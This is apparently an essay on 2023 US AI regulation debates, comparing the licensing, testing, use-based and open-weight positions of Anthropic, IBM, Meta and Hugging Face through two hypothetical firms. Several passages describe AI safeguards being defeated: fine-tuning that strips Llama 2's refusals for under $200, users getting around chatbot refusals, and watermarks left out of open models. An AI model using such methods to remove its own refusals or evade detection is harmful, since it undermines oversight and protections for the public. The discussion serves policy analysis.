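The remark about open-source models applied to a narrower group of competitors. Amodei's written testimony mentioned these models only as one route open to bad actors, but Blumenthal asked about them at the hearing, citing Meta's LLaMA models as an example. Amodei answered that the risks of the open models released so far were "relatively limited", and that small and medium-sized ones might well do more good than harm. He was worried about the trend toward larger ones, which their developers could not correct or withdraw after release. He thought the large companies that spent tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on such models should have different obligations from the small developers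 people usually associate with open source. He said there might be ways to release weights with guardrails that were harder to remove, and that advocates of openness should be challenged to find them.

Meta would have had to solve that problem before releasing a sufficiently powerful model, unlike Anthropic, which kept its weights private. This is the clearest commercial advantage Anthropic stood to gain from Amodei's advice. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Amodei that autumn of corporate lobbying. The technical point is correct regardless of who benefits. Bengio, a university professor who said he had supported open source throughout his career, gave the senators a similar warning.

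### Alder and Birch take the tests

Suppose Alder, the firm that keeps its weights, plans a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations. It registers the run and starts without waiting for an answer. Halfway through, testers find that the model gives partly correct answers about a dangerous laboratory procedure. Alder trains it to refuse such questions. The model passes at the next checkpoint and again before release, and Alder starts selling access. A few months later, a user finds a way around the refusals. The agency orders a recall, and Alder can switch the model off that day.

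Birch has also trained its model to refuse, and it behaves just as Alder's does in the same tests. But Birch intends to post the weights, and anyone who downloads them can train the model further until it stops refusing. Anthropic told NTIA that auditors should be able to do this further training themselves, partly to see what a bad actor could achieve with it. If the testers do this and count the result, Birch's model may fail tests that Alder's passed. Birch would then have to keep the dangerous knowledge out of the model, which is harder than teaching it to refuse. If the model did pass, a later recall would have little effect.

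Little of this applies to Alder's customers. The restaurant app doesn't need its own test. But Anthropic argued that developers shouldn't be solely liable for every harm, so the bank might be liable for its credit decisions. If Alder had copied Anthropic's 2023 terms of use, which prohibited customers from using the model to determine financial eligibility, it would have had to turn the bank away.

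### Anthropic's money and products in 2023

Anthropic released its first commercial model, Claude, in March 2023, and Claude 2 in July, two weeks before the hearing. Both were closed models. Anthropic sold access to businesses and offered Claude 2 to the public as a chatbot, so it competed directly with OpenAI.

Training these models cost far more than a young company could earn from them, and Anthropic depended on investors. In May 2023 it announced a $450 million funding round led by the venture capital firm Spark Capital. Google was already an investor. At the hearing, Senator Hawley cited press reports that Google had put in $300 million for a stake of at least 10 percent, and Amodei said that sounded broadly correct. He added that Google controlled no board seats and that the relationship was mainly about hardware. The investment came with a commitment to spend on cloud computing.

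Anthropic's ties to cloud companies grew after Dario Amodei testified. In September Amazon announced it would invest up to $4 billion, and Anthropic made Amazon its main cloud provider. In October Google agreed to invest up to $2 billion. Anthropic ran no cloud business, so a data center license like the one Microsoft proposed would have applied to its investors and suppliers rather than to Anthropic.

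His advice suited Anthropic fairly well. The company had no open-weight models to defend and no chips to export, and it was already doing much of the testing. In its letter to NTIA, Anthropic supported the National AI Research Resource, the proposed public computing program that Microsoft also backed. The letter warned that without more public investment, a handful of companies with mainly commercial motives would control the future of AI. This support fits Anthropic's market position less well, because more public computing could have helped new competitors.

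Requiring models to pass tests before release was also riskier for Anthropic than for its richest rivals. If a regulator had held back the next Claude for a year, Anthropic would have had to keep selling the old one while asking investors for more money. Microsoft would still have had Windows, Office and Azure to sell during a similar delay to the next GPT model.

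## IBM: rules for uses, not for models

IBM wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI according to their risk and to leave the models mostly alone, whereas Microsoft and Anthropic wanted the government to check the most capable models before their public release. Christina Montgomery argued for IBM's approach on May 16, 2023, at the hearing where Sam Altman suggested licenses. She used IBM's name for it, "precision regulation."

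The written statement *Testimony of Christina Montgomery* (2023) compares AI to a wrench, which people can use to assemble a desk or build an airplane. Airplanes have to meet much stricter rules than desks, but those rules apply to the airplane, and hardly anyone worries about regulating the wrench.

The analogy works for tools that do harm mainly through products somebody already inspects, but less well for explosives. Most buyers of explosives are in mining or construction, but an American business still needs a federal license to make or sell them, because inspecting mines and buildings wouldn't stop a bomber. Montgomery told the senators that AI was "just a tool". Whether IBM was right depends a good deal on whether a foundation model is more like the tools that suit the analogy or more like explosives.

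### The four parts

Montgomery's plan started with different rules for different risks. She argued that a chatbot that recommends restaurants has little effect on society, and that the strictest rules should go to systems that help decide on credit, housing or jobs. Her examples happen to match Alder's two customers.

A company has to know in advance which group it is in, so IBM also wanted an official definition of high-risk uses. Montgomery suggested judging a use partly by how severe and how likely the harm could be. When Senator John Kennedy asked her what laws Congress should pass, she mentioned the European Union's AI Act, then still a draft, which would outlaw some uses as too dangerous (Hygo News, *This is your chance to tell us how to get this right*). Rules on uses can therefore be stricter than a license, because they can ban a use outright, as long as lawmakers can specify the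 use.

The third part was disclosure. Consumers should know when they are dealing with an AI system and whether they can ask for a person instead. Montgomery also wanted the law to make developers disclose technical information about how they built a model, how well it performs and what data they trained it on. This second duty would apply however the model was used, so it is the kind of rule about the technology itself that IBM said it opposed. It is a mild one, though, since no official could block a release because of what the developer disclosed.

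Finally, companies would have to conduct impact assessments for high-risk uses, testing their systems for bias and other effects on the public, and attest that they had done so. The business using the system would have to keep monitoring and retesting it. A bank, for example, might run 10,000 old applications through a new credit model and find that it approves 62 percent of men but 48 percent of women with similar incomes and debts. The bank would have to record the gap, and existing lending law would give it a strong reason to fix the model.

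Montgomery wanted companies to reduce bias in some especially sensitive systems, such as those for law enforcement, but she did not say how much would be enough, or that a system had to reach a certain score before anyone could use it. This is close to the weak version of a mandatory test. The legal scholar Margot Kaminski argued in *The Developing Law of AI* that regulators focused too narrowly on impact assessments and would have to do better than "light-touch risk regulation".

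### The paper from 2020

Hagemann and Leclerc (2020), the directors of IBM's Policy Lab, set out precision regulation on January 21, 2020, almost three years before ChatGPT, so IBM did not invent it to answer Altman. Ginni Rometty, then IBM's chief executive, announced the lab, an in-house think tank, at Davos the same day, according to CIO Dive. The headline on the news report by Brody and Carville (2020), *The next frontier in tech policy*, described IBM's proposal as being about anti-bias rules, which is fair, since Hagemann and Leclerc discussed bias more than any other harm.

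The paper, IBM's *Precision Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, called on companies to appoint an official responsible for AI ethics, assess risks, tell people when they are dealing with AI, explain its decisions, and test it for bias. Montgomery repeated most of this in 2023. The demand for explanations changed most. In 2020 IBM wanted any system that made important decisions about people to be able to show how and why it reached a conclusion. Montgomery's four parts required only information about the model in general, which is much easier to supply. Nobody could reliably trace how GPT-4 arrived at a particular answer, so the original demand might have kept models like it out of lending.

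IBM became stricter in another respect. Hagemann and Leclerc hoped that agreed standards and incentives would get companies to test for bias, without "cumbersome" new requirements specific to AI, but Montgomery asked Congress to require bias assessments.

The 2020 paper also divided responsibility between "providers", who supply research and tools, and "owners", who train, control or operate the model that goes into commercial use. Foundation models make that division awkward. Alder trains its model, but the bank puts it to use and cannot look inside it. In *What policymakers need to know about foundation models*, IBM advised focusing on deployers, the businesses that put an AI system to use.

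### From "serious error" to "regulatory capture"

Montgomery's written testimony does not mention licenses for AI. The word "license" occurs only where she says that society grants IBM its "license to operate". She complained that some people wanted to regulate AI "in a vacuum", apart from its applications, and called this a "serious error" that would hold back innovation. A license for developers would be regulation of that kind, so IBM's opposition to licensing follows from her argument, though she did not say so.

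Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, made the same general point in July, according to Tech Brew's *Chuck Schumer seeks to understand AI before Congress regulates it* (2023): "You must regulate use cases". He said much the same in May 2026, according to Fox Business' *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna warns Washington must find 'Goldilocks' middle ground*.

By September 2023, licensing had become more than a remark by Altman. Montgomery said in an interview that the rules couldn't be written by "a handful of companies" (Tyler Morning Telegraph, *IBM exec explains the difference between it and prominent AI competitors*, 2023).

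Krishna then explicitly attacked licensing in a statement published no later than October. He made three recommendations: regulate the risks of AI instead of its algorithms, hold its creators and deployers accountable, and support open innovation instead of a licensing regime. He wrote that licensing risked creating "a form of regulatory capture" and would raise costs, put small companies and open-source developers at a disadvantage, and entrench the market power of a few firms. He said it would do this "inadvertently", so he stopped short of accusing Microsoft of planning it.

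Krishna's argument about small companies is a weak objection to Microsoft's plan, which covered only frontier models, but a stronger one to the Blumenthal-Hawley framework, which could also cover less capable models. He did not distinguish between the two proposals.

As a precedent, Krishna also wrote that the United States has never licensed the invention of new chips and instead regulates when, where and how people use them. This was an odd example in 2023, when American firms already needed an export license to sell certain advanced chips to China, and the government identified those chips by their performance. Krishna was right that nobody needs permission to invent a chip, but the export rule requires sellers to get permission above a threshold of capability, which is fairly close to what Microsoft proposed.

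### Courts, agencies and the states

Montgomery had answered written questions from senators on June 5. In *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery* (2023), she asked for a federal law that would preempt, or override, state laws on similar problems. A company selling to banks in fifty states could then follow one set of rules, but a state that found the federal rules too weak could not add its own.

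She wanted agencies with technical expertise to enforce the new law, without a private right of action, so a person harmed by a violation could not sue under it. If the agency had too few staff or little interest in the case, that person would need another law to sue under. A rejected borrower probably could sue, because existing lending law allows private suits.

IBM also did not want a new framework for liability, the question of who pays when AI causes harm. Altman had told the senators that one was necessary, but Montgomery thought courts could settle most cases with common law, the rules judges have built up through past decisions.

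Krishna sounded quite different in the fall, when he told POLITICO in *IBM CEO* that legal liability for what they create makes people much more accountable. He wanted developers to answer for flaws in their systems and deployers to answer for using them badly, so that an employer couldn't escape a discrimination charge by blaming its software. In his statement he warned against another Section 230, the 1996 law that protects online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post.

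Krishna's position is compatible with Montgomery's. She had also rejected Section 230 protection for AI, and a company can oppose both a new liability law and a new immunity, leaving people to sue under existing law. Still, it is a little strange to praise liability while asking Congress not to let people sue under the AI law it passes. Krishna did not tell POLITICO how lawmakers should enforce the accountability he wanted. In 2020, IBM had suggested some liability protection for companies that certified that they met recognized standards.

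Nicola Hodson, IBM's chief executive for the UK and Ireland, wrote in *Now is the time for global collaboration on AI* (2023) that policymakers should not "grant broad exemptions from liability through licensing regimes". She didn't explain how a license would create such an exemption, but a developer facing a lawsuit might well argue that the government had approved its model.

### A crime that no product was built for

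Credit scoring is an easy case for IBM's approach because lawmakers know that lending is risky, the bank is easy to find, and agencies already supervise the bank.

Suppose a swindler pays for a general chatbot and has it write 10,000 emails, each tailored to a different retiree, to trick them into giving up their bank passwords. Nobody built a product for this, and the chatbot only drafted emails, which was one of Montgomery's examples of a low-risk use. The swindler is the person putting the model to a dangerous use, so the duty to file an impact assessment would fall to him, and he won't file one.

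Under precision regulation, the company behind the chatbot would have to tell customers they were talking to an AI and publish some facts about the model. None of the four parts of Montgomery's proposal would clearly require the company to look for swindlers or make the model refuse them.

IBM could make a decent reply based on existing law and what Montgomery and Krishna said. Fraud and making a biological weapon are crimes whatever tool the criminal uses, and the police can arrest someone for attempting to make such a weapon. A victim might also sue the chatbot company for negligence, and a company that expects such lawsuits has a reason to train its model to refuse harmful requests and to close suspicious accounts. Krishna gave a similar example of a developer who creates a financial algorithm that promotes fraud. Montgomery's June answers also included a mechanism for finding harms that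 existing agencies couldn't remedy. If these measures failed, Congress might treat offering a general chatbot to the public as a high-risk use in itself, although that would come close to regulating the model.

IBM could add that a licensing requirement might not have stopped the swindler either, because GPT-4 would presumably have received a license and the swindler could have used it to write convincing emails.

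This argument is fairly convincing for fraud, where the losses are serious but limited and a license would prevent few of them. It is less convincing on liability than Krishna suggested, because courts are often reluctant to blame a company for a crime that a stranger chose to commit. Software makers have mostly escaped liability in the United States, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* (2025) points out. Judges could change this for AI one case at a time. A framework from Congress might change it faster, but IBM had told Congress that it didn't need to write one.

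The reply is weakest for the large-scale attacks that Dario Amodei described to the same subcommittee in July. A person willing to start an epidemic may not be afraid of prison. Victims could not collect more from the developer than it was worth, so the threat of a lawsuit would deter it too little when the harm was far greater than it could pay for. A rule that applies before release at least has a chance of preventing the attack.

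The disagreement was therefore partly about how dangerous models would become, and how soon. Montgomery said in May that AI systems were "within our control today", and in September she thought regulators had more important things to work on than unlikely hypotheticals. That was a reasonable basis for regulating the models of 2023, but Amodei was worried about those of 2025 and 2026. Even Hugging Face, which shared IBM's support for open models, objected to regulating deployment alone.

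### Alder and Birch under IBM's rules

Alder could train and release its model without asking anyone's permission. It would have to publish the technical information, and Congress might also require it to appoint an AI ethics official. The restaurant app would need to tell its users that they were talking to an AI.

The bank would have to do most of the work, assessing the model before using it for credit decisions and retesting it afterwards. It would also need Alder's help, because it can't inspect the weights and what Alder publishes may not be enough to explain a particular result. If the bank found a bias that neither firm could remove, lending law might force it to find another model or go back to its old method.

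Posting the weights would put Birch at a disadvantage under Microsoft's or Anthropic's plan, but not under IBM's, which would give Birch the same duties as Alder. The bank might prefer Birch's model, because it could run the model on its own machines, examine it and retrain it. But Alder could close the swindler's account if he used its model, while Birch would have no way to cut him off if he had downloaded its model.

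### What IBM sold in 2023

IBM sold to businesses and governments. Montgomery told the Senate that IBM was not a consumer-facing company, and IBM (2023) reported more than 4,000 government and corporate users of its cloud platform in fields such as finance, telecommunications and health care. Rules on high-risk uses would affect banks and hospitals among the first, so IBM was asking for rules that would cost its own customers money.

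IBM was also preparing to sell businesses tools for building and managing AI. On May 9, a week before the hearing, it announced a set of products called watsonx. IBM said one part would let businesses train, adapt and deploy models, and another would store their data. A third, watsonx.governance, which IBM unveiled in November, helped them keep track of risks and rules. A post on IBM's community site, *AI oversight in government*, reproduced Montgomery's testimony and said customers could use watsonx.governance to manage many of the issues she discussed, such as transparency and bias. A license for frontier developers would have applied to perhaps a dozen companies, while rules on uses would have applied to thousands, many of which would have wanted software like this.

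Krishna's call for liability also suited IBM better than some of its competitors. He acknowledged to POLITICO that IBM would face legal risk, but said the risk was limited because IBM mostly built models for other companies, which had a financial interest in obeying the law. By contrast, anyone could use ChatGPT or Llama 2. Arnold's *IBM Tries to Ease Customers' Qualms About Using Generative A.I.* reports that on September 28 IBM offered to cover its customers against copyright claims over its generative AI. Microsoft had already made a similar offer.

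Licensing is harder to explain this way, because IBM was not trying to build the largest models. Krishna told TIME that in 2020 the company had considered putting all its investment into one very large model and decided against it. He estimated that the cost of running a model grows with the square of its size, so a model with a trillion parameters costs 10,000 times as much to run as one with 10 billion. Few businesses would pay that much more for a slightly better answer. IBM's first Granite models, released in September 2023, had 13 billion parameters. By a common rule of thumb, training one took roughly 10^23 operations, about a thousandth of the threshold that Anthropic had suggested for registering training runs.

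A license at that level would have burdened OpenAI and Google but not IBM's Granite models, which would have helped IBM compete. IBM had a reputation for being late to AI, and watsonx had brought in only low hundreds of millions of dollars in bookings in the third quarter, according to Storyboard18's *Having safeguards is better than having no guardrails* (2023). IBM's total revenue that year was about $62 billion. If IBM had only wanted to slow down the leaders, it would have had good reason to support Microsoft's plan.

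One reason it might not have is that it made money from other people's open models. In August 2023 IBM said it would offer Llama 2 on watsonx, and it also worked with Hugging Face. IBM knew this business well from Red Hat, which it had bought in 2019 for $34 billion. Red Hat develops open-source software that anyone can copy, and charges companies for support, updates and tools. Similarly, a watsonx customer could choose a free model and pay IBM to run and adapt it. IBM kept Granite's weights closed in 2023, so it was mostly defending the open release of other developers' models that year, including when it promoted open release with Meta through the AI Alliance in December.

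The Blumenthal-Hawley framework threatened IBM more directly than Microsoft's plan did. If the oversight body had decided that hiring or lending was a high-risk situation, IBM might have needed a license for a model it built for that purpose, even one as small as Granite.

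## Meta and Hugging Face: the case for open models against licensing

Arvind Krishna complained that licensing would hurt open-source developers, but IBM kept its own Granite models closed in 2023, so his complaint was mostly about other companies. Meta and Hugging Face had more to lose, because Meta made Llama 2, that year's best-known open-weight language model, and Hugging Face ran a website where developers published and downloaded such models. Each company sent a witness to Congress. Neither witness mentioned a government license in prepared testimony, but both defended open release, which a license like the one Microsoft proposed could have made impossible for the most capable models.

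### What a license would ask of an open-weight developer

Once someone has downloaded a model, its developer can't see what they ask it and may not know who they are, since anyone with the file can pass it on. The largest version of Llama 2 was a file of about 140 gigabytes that people could run on any powerful enough machine, so Meta couldn't confine it to a licensed data center. A developer that discovers a dangerous fault can only publish a better version and ask everyone to switch.

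In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access, and within about two weeks somebody had posted the weights for anyone to download. VentureBeat reported that senators wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, in June because they worried that people would use the leaked model for spam, fraud and malware. By then Meta could do little about the copies.

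Counting the rules for data centers and customers, Microsoft's plan had nine requirements that would have affected a model's developer. An open-weight developer could have met some of them fully and others hardly at all:

| Microsoft's condition | Could a developer meet it and still post the weights? |
|---|---|
| Notify the regulator before a large training run | Yes |
| Assess the model's risks | Yes, but it must also consider what other people could turn the model into |
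| Have inside and outside experts test the model before release | Yes |
| Pass checkpoints along the way | Yes |
| Control deployment according to the risk | Partly: it can choose whom to give the file to, but not whom they give it to |
| Monitor the model after release | Only on its own servers, and through reports from users |
| Use a licensed data center | Yes for training, no for copies that other people run |
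| Know its customers | No, once the file is public |
| Label what the model produces | Only if users leave the labeling switched on |

Before releasing a model, an open-weight developer could do nearly everything Microsoft wanted. In *Open Hearing* (2024), the Senate Intelligence Committee's record of a September 19, 2023 hearing, Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, described how Meta prepared Llama 2. He said that Meta removed the most toxic material from the training data, and that a group separate from the model's designers spent thousands of hours trying to make it produce dangerous or offensive text. He also mentioned tests by friendly hackers at DEF CON, but that conference met in August, three weeks after the release, so its findings could improve only later versions.

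Controls on deployment are harder with open models, because the developer has to build them into something that other people can edit. *Written Testimony of Clement Delangue* (Delangue, 2023), which the chief executive of Hugging Face gave to a House committee in June, lists among technical safeguards the safety filter that came with Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator. The filter blocks sexual images, but it is separate code that people can switch off when they run Stable Diffusion on their own computers.

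No open-weight developer could have kept a license if the licensing agency had required monitoring and customer checks for every copy, but some could have if it had accepted thorough testing instead. Microsoft's proposal allowed for this to a small extent, because its controls on deployment depended partly on how well users and others could manage the remaining risk. Microsoft did not say how an agency should apply that to a model anyone could download.

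Whether a licensing rule would have covered Meta's models depends just as much on the threshold. Meta trained the largest Llama 2 model with roughly 8 × 10^23 operations, less than a hundredth of the 10^26 that Anthropic had suggested for registering training runs. Even Llama 3.1, the much larger model that Meta released in July 2024, took about 4 × 10^25. A licensing rule with Anthropic's threshold would not have applied to either model. But the Blumenthal-Hawley framework named GPT-4 as an example of a model that needed a license, and outside estimates put GPT-4 at around 2 × 10^25. A threshold low enough to include GPT-4 would probably have included Llama 3.1 too.

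A licensing law would also have to deal with modified versions. Suppose 3,000 people download a licensed model and each trains it further on their own data. Most end up with a slightly better tool for some narrow job, but one person removes the model's refusals. Requiring 3,000 new licenses would be absurd, but if the law requires none, nobody examines the one version that has become dangerous. This is less of a problem for a closed developer, because customers who want to adapt its model usually do so on its servers.

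### Outside scrutiny and irreversible release

Meta and Hugging Face argued that openness makes AI safer because it lets more people examine a model and find its faults. Delangue told the House committee about research on watermarking, which hides a statistical signal in a model's text so that a detector can identify the text as machine-written. Researchers at the University of Maryland had tested a watermarking method on OPT, an open-weight model from Meta.

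A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and then choosing among the likely ones. The Maryland method uses the previous word to sort the vocabulary at random into two lists and makes the words on one, the "green" list, a little more likely. If the lists are the same length, a person who writes 200 words will use about 100 green ones by chance. A text of that length with 140 green words almost certainly came from a watermarked model. The researchers had to change the probabilities while the model was writing. They could do that with OPT, but OpenAI did not give outsiders that kind of access to GPT-4.

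The same access that helped researchers develop watermarking also lets users leave the watermark out. LeCun told the senators that watermarks were feasible for images, video and audio if the whole industry adopted a common standard, but that there was no easy way to hide one in text. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer can ignore such a standard in any medium, so watermarking is easiest to defeat on open models.

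Closed models had safety problems too. Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the September hearing, said ChatGPT's protections had failed after very little effort to get around them. He saw this as a reason for openness, since more friendly hackers could test an open model. Delangue told TIME that regulators can't regulate something they don't understand. Rumman Chowdhury, an AI researcher who testified with Delangue in June, said companies often silenced well-meaning hackers by threatening to sue them. When a model is open, the company can't stop people from studying weights they have already downloaded.

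The main objection to open models is that nobody can undo a release. At the House Science Committee's June hearing, Jason Matheny, the head of the research organization RAND, recommended requiring some red teaming before anyone published the largest models, because afterwards "we're unable to take it back". A developer that passed the tests could still have posted the weights, so his proposal is closer to a mandatory test than to Microsoft's license.

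Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who testified with LeCun, thought openness suited basic technology, such as the protocols that run the internet, better than it suited specific powerful models. He preferred the way OpenAI offered ChatGPT, which let the company set rules for users and had kept out developers in China. Researchers could still study such a model through its online interface. Ding also mentioned a proposal to let outsiders examine a model at several stages of its training. This would provide some of the scrutiny LeCun wanted without an irreversible release, but outsiders would depend on the developer for access.

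LeCun's favorite comparison was with the internet, which runs largely on open-source software. He said open platforms had won because they were more secure and easier to adapt. The comparison works well for faults that hurt the user. If someone finds a hole in a web server's software, the developers publish a repair and the server's owner has good reason to install it. The comparison works badly for misuse, where the user causes the harm, because a criminal who wants a model without refusals won't install an update that restores them.

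In October 2023 Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish reported that they had undone most of the safety training that made Llama 2 refuse harmful requests, for less than $200 per model and using a single graphics chip. The result supports Anthropic's advice that auditors should try this kind of retraining themselves. It doesn't show that Llama 2 was dangerous, because a model that no longer refuses can still answer only with the information it has.

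LeCun had two replies to worries about misuse. The first was that people had been able to download open language models for three years and the harm had not materialized. That is a fair point about weak models, and Dario Amodei had conceded in July that the open models released so far posed limited risks, but it can't show what would happen with much stronger ones. The second was that good people had more resources than bad people and could use AI to defend themselves. He pointed to the removal of terrorist propaganda from social networks, where AI had helped a great deal. That kind of defense suits spam or propaganda, because a company can improve its filter the next day. It is much less comforting against a biological attack, where a vaccine may take months and the attacker needs to succeed only once.

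Some defenders of openness thought restrictions would be the greater danger. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay published by the research and teaching group fast.ai, argued that rules against sharing models would not stop the worst people, who could train their own or obtain one through bribery, blackmail or theft. Everyone else would have to go without, and the few groups that still had the most powerful models might become stronger than any state. This is a serious worry, but training or stealing a frontier model takes money and skill, which most criminals lack. A license could have kept such models from many people even if it failed to stop a hostile government.

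### Meta and its chief scientist

LeCun attacked his competitors' ideas about regulation more bluntly than Meta did in its official statements, so his views and the company's are worth distinguishing. In *Testimony of Yann LeCun*, his written statement for the September hearing, LeCun (2023) said his work at Meta did not involve developing products or policies. Even so, much of the statement matched Meta's official position. He named safety and access as the two defining issues for AI, as Zuckerberg had done at a private Senate forum six days earlier. He also wrote that not every model can or should be open, as Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, had said in a *Financial Times* article in July.

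LeCun's written testimony is fairly friendly to regulators and does not mention licensing. He praised the White House's voluntary commitments as a reasonable balance between today's concerns and future risks. He welcomed work with regulators on transparency requirements, red-teaming standards and "safety mitigations". He did not say whether these standards should be binding, or whether a model that failed a test could still be released. The only hint of opposition was his hope that American-led rules would offer an alternative to approaches "designed to curtail American innovation".

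Nobody at the hearing asked LeCun about government licenses. Senator Jon Ossoff, who had questioned Brad Smith about them a week earlier, instead asked whether LeCun wanted the government to require open-source models. LeCun said the government should certainly not mandate them, but that they should not be "regulated out of existence" either. He argued that making the basic technology open was the way to make it safe, and gave this as both his own view and Meta's policy. This was the opposite of the argument that AI would become too dangerous for the public to have.

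LeCun accepted more regulation for products built on top of the models. When Warner asked whether the public should simply trust companies to test their own systems, LeCun answered "that's why we have regulations", and gave driver-assistance systems and software that reads medical scans as examples. This is close to IBM's precision regulation. He also told Senator Ron Wyden that the principles of a bill requiring companies to test AI for harmful bias agreed with his and Meta's thinking, though he did not know the details. Warner's view that LeCun would still leave most release decisions to the companies seems accurate.

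LeCun went well beyond the written testimony on one point. The testimony said there was a role for both proprietary and open models. But LeCun told Ossoff that in a decade or two, an AI assistant might handle all of a person's dealings with the digital world. He said the systems behind these assistants would hold all human knowledge, and that it would be too dangerous for one private company to own them. So he wanted openness even for AI as intelligent as people, the kind Amodei and Matheny would have been most cautious about.

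In October LeCun told the *Financial Times* that regulating AI research and development was counterproductive, and that the big companies calling for it wanted "regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety". In a post on X at the end of the month, he accused Sam Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, of "massive corporate lobbying" and of attempting to capture the regulation of the industry. He wrote that if they succeeded in getting open AI regulated out of existence, a small number of companies would control AI. Requiring a license to train a model would regulate research and development, so these remarks are much stronger evidence that he opposed licensing than his testimony is. However, he posted under his own name, and the remarks are evidence of his views, not necessarily Meta's.

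Clegg made a milder argument in July, the day after Meta released Llama 2, when he told the BBC that warnings about existential danger mostly concerned models that didn't exist yet. He said the models Meta was releasing were far short of that, and "in many ways they're quite stupid". This was a reasonable defense of Llama 2, but it gave no reason to exempt a much more capable model from a license, and Meta clearly intended to build one. In his *Financial Times* article, he acknowledged that openness was not altruism and that Meta believed it was in its own interest.

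Meta made a fuller argument to NTIA in March 2024. In an executive order, President Biden had told NTIA to ask the public about powerful models with widely available weights and to report to him on their benefits and risks. Meta (2024) replied that open source was the foundation of American innovation and technological leadership. It wanted developers to choose how open to be, along what it called a "spectrum of openness", according to The Decoder's *Meta continues to advocate for open source AI*. Meta also argued that closed models often only appear secure, because their faults can go unnoticed for a long time, and that if attackers break into one, only its developer has the information needed to limit the damage.

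A developer's right to choose how to release a model is incompatible with a license that an agency can refuse. The comment is therefore good evidence that Meta opposed licensing by early 2024, though it came too late to show what the company thought when Altman testified. In July 2024, NTIA recommended that the government monitor open-weight models but not restrict them for now.

### Hugging Face's advice in June 2023

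Hugging Face submitted its comment to NTIA on June 12, 2023, the last day of the comment period, according to the company's *AI Policy @🤗*. Yacine Jernite and Irene Solaiman signed the comment and asked for more oversight than one might expect from a company that hosted other people's models.

Hugging Face wanted accountability at every stage, from the choice of training data to the decision about where to use the finished system. It thought that looking only at deployment, though tempting, would put duties on businesses that lacked the information to fulfill them. A bank that finds a bias caused by the training data can't correct the cause and may not be able to see it, whereas the developer chose the data and could have documented it. Companies that face checks only at the end might also settle for what Hugging Face called "surface-level compliance" and leave the deeper faults until they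 had done significant harm. This is a good objection to IBM's plan, although IBM also wanted developers to disclose some information about training.

A few passages of the comment are quite strict. Jernite and Solaiman wrote that nobody should deploy a model commercially without evaluating its performance and risks. They wanted a central repository of audits, as public as possible, and said trade secrets could not override the need to share technical details with outside auditors. They even discussed formal certification, which would be close to a license if companies needed it before they could sell a model. They wanted the threshold for requiring it set correctly, because large companies could afford the lawyers much more easily than universities, nonprofits and small firms.

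They opposed a system that the public could not see into, and warned against mechanisms likely to "enshrine the role of a few companies in unilaterally shaping" AI's development. They did not name licensing, but the warning applies fairly well to Microsoft's plan, under which an agency would have dealt mostly with a handful of developers, relying on their expertise and on information they might want to keep secret.

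In his written testimony ten days later, Delangue did not object to government licenses either. He asked for wider access to models and training data, for detailed documentation, and for more money for NIST. Like Microsoft and Anthropic, he supported the National AI Research Resource. He admitted that a fully open system could attract malicious actors, and that every system needed some protection against misuse. Hugging Face itself required documentation, restricted access to some sensitive models, and moderated what people posted.

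He also cited a Stanford study that graded developers against the draft EU AI Act. BLOOM, an open model from a project Hugging Face had helped organize, scored above 75 percent, while Anthropic and some others scored below 25 percent. However, many of the study's requirements were about disclosure, so an open project was bound to do well, and the result is only weak evidence about whether BLOOM was safer than Claude.

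At the hearing, Delangue sounded more like IBM. Asked how Congress could avoid stifling innovation, he compared AI to software and said the important thing was "to regulate the final use cases". This seems to conflict with the comment his company had just sent to NTIA, which warned against concentrating on the last stage. He may have been simplifying for a five-minute exchange, or he and his policy staff may have disagreed.

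Representative Zoe Lofgren said licensing seemed daunting for a technology that Congress barely understood, compared the idea with simple registration, and invited any of the witnesses to comment. Chowdhury answered that onerous licensing would stop students from experimenting, and suggested that licensing should depend on how many people a product affected. Hugging Face's Delangue did not respond, so the company's opposition to licensing is an inference from its arguments about openness and concentrated power. That inference is fairly safe for Microsoft's version of a license, which included monitoring and customer checks, but much less safe for a certificate that a developer could earn before posting a model's weights.

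### The AI Alliance

Hugging Face joined the AI Alliance that IBM and Meta started in December, as did fast.ai and Stability AI, which developed Stable Diffusion. Other members included chipmakers such as AMD and Cerebras, manufacturers such as Dell and Sony, and public bodies and nonprofits such as CERN, NASA and the Cleveland Clinic.

The Alliance's launch announcement promised to develop tests, tools and open models, encourage a wider choice of AI chips, and educate policymakers about benefits, risks and "precision regulation". It did not attack licensing. "Precision regulation" was IBM's phrase, but the group also included Hugging Face, which had argued in June that regulating uses was not enough. Because the members were as varied as NASA and Dell, the membership list is better evidence of support for open research than of opposition to any particular law.

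### Birch asks for a license

Suppose Birch, the invented firm that posts its weights, trains a model above the license threshold. The model passes every test, but when the agency asks how Birch will monitor it after release, Birch has no good answer.

The open-model company could keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, but then it would have the same kind of business as Alder. It could give the weights only to universities and hospitals that the agency approves, but someone might leak them, as someone leaked LLaMA's. It could train a smaller model that needs no license, but Alder would keep its lead. Or it could ask the agency to accept the test results alone, but then the license would do little more than Amodei's mandatory tests.

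Suppose the agency agrees to this last request and Birch posts the weights. A graduate student examines them and discovers that a certain odd phrase makes the model reveal private information other people have given it. Birch publishes a corrected version, and the bank that uses the model for credit decisions installs it the next morning. If Alder's model had the same flaw, the student might never have found it.

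But the swindler who writes to retirees has downloaded Birch's model too, and he keeps the old copy when Birch improves the model's ability to recognize fraud. Alder could make the same improvement for all its users at once, including him. The agency's decision should depend largely on which kind of fault is more likely to do serious harm. For the models of 2023, it was probably the kind the student found, but a copy that nobody can update is the bigger problem if the model could help someone start an epidemic.

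### What Meta and Hugging Face sold in 2023

Roughly 98 percent of Meta's 2023 revenue of about $135 billion came from ads on Facebook, Instagram and its other services. The company had no cloud business like Microsoft's, and unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, it didn't depend on selling access to a model. Zuckerberg told investors in April that because Meta wasn't selling cloud computing, it had little reason to keep its AI tools proprietary, and that it would gain if the industry standardized on them, because it could then use the improvements other people made.

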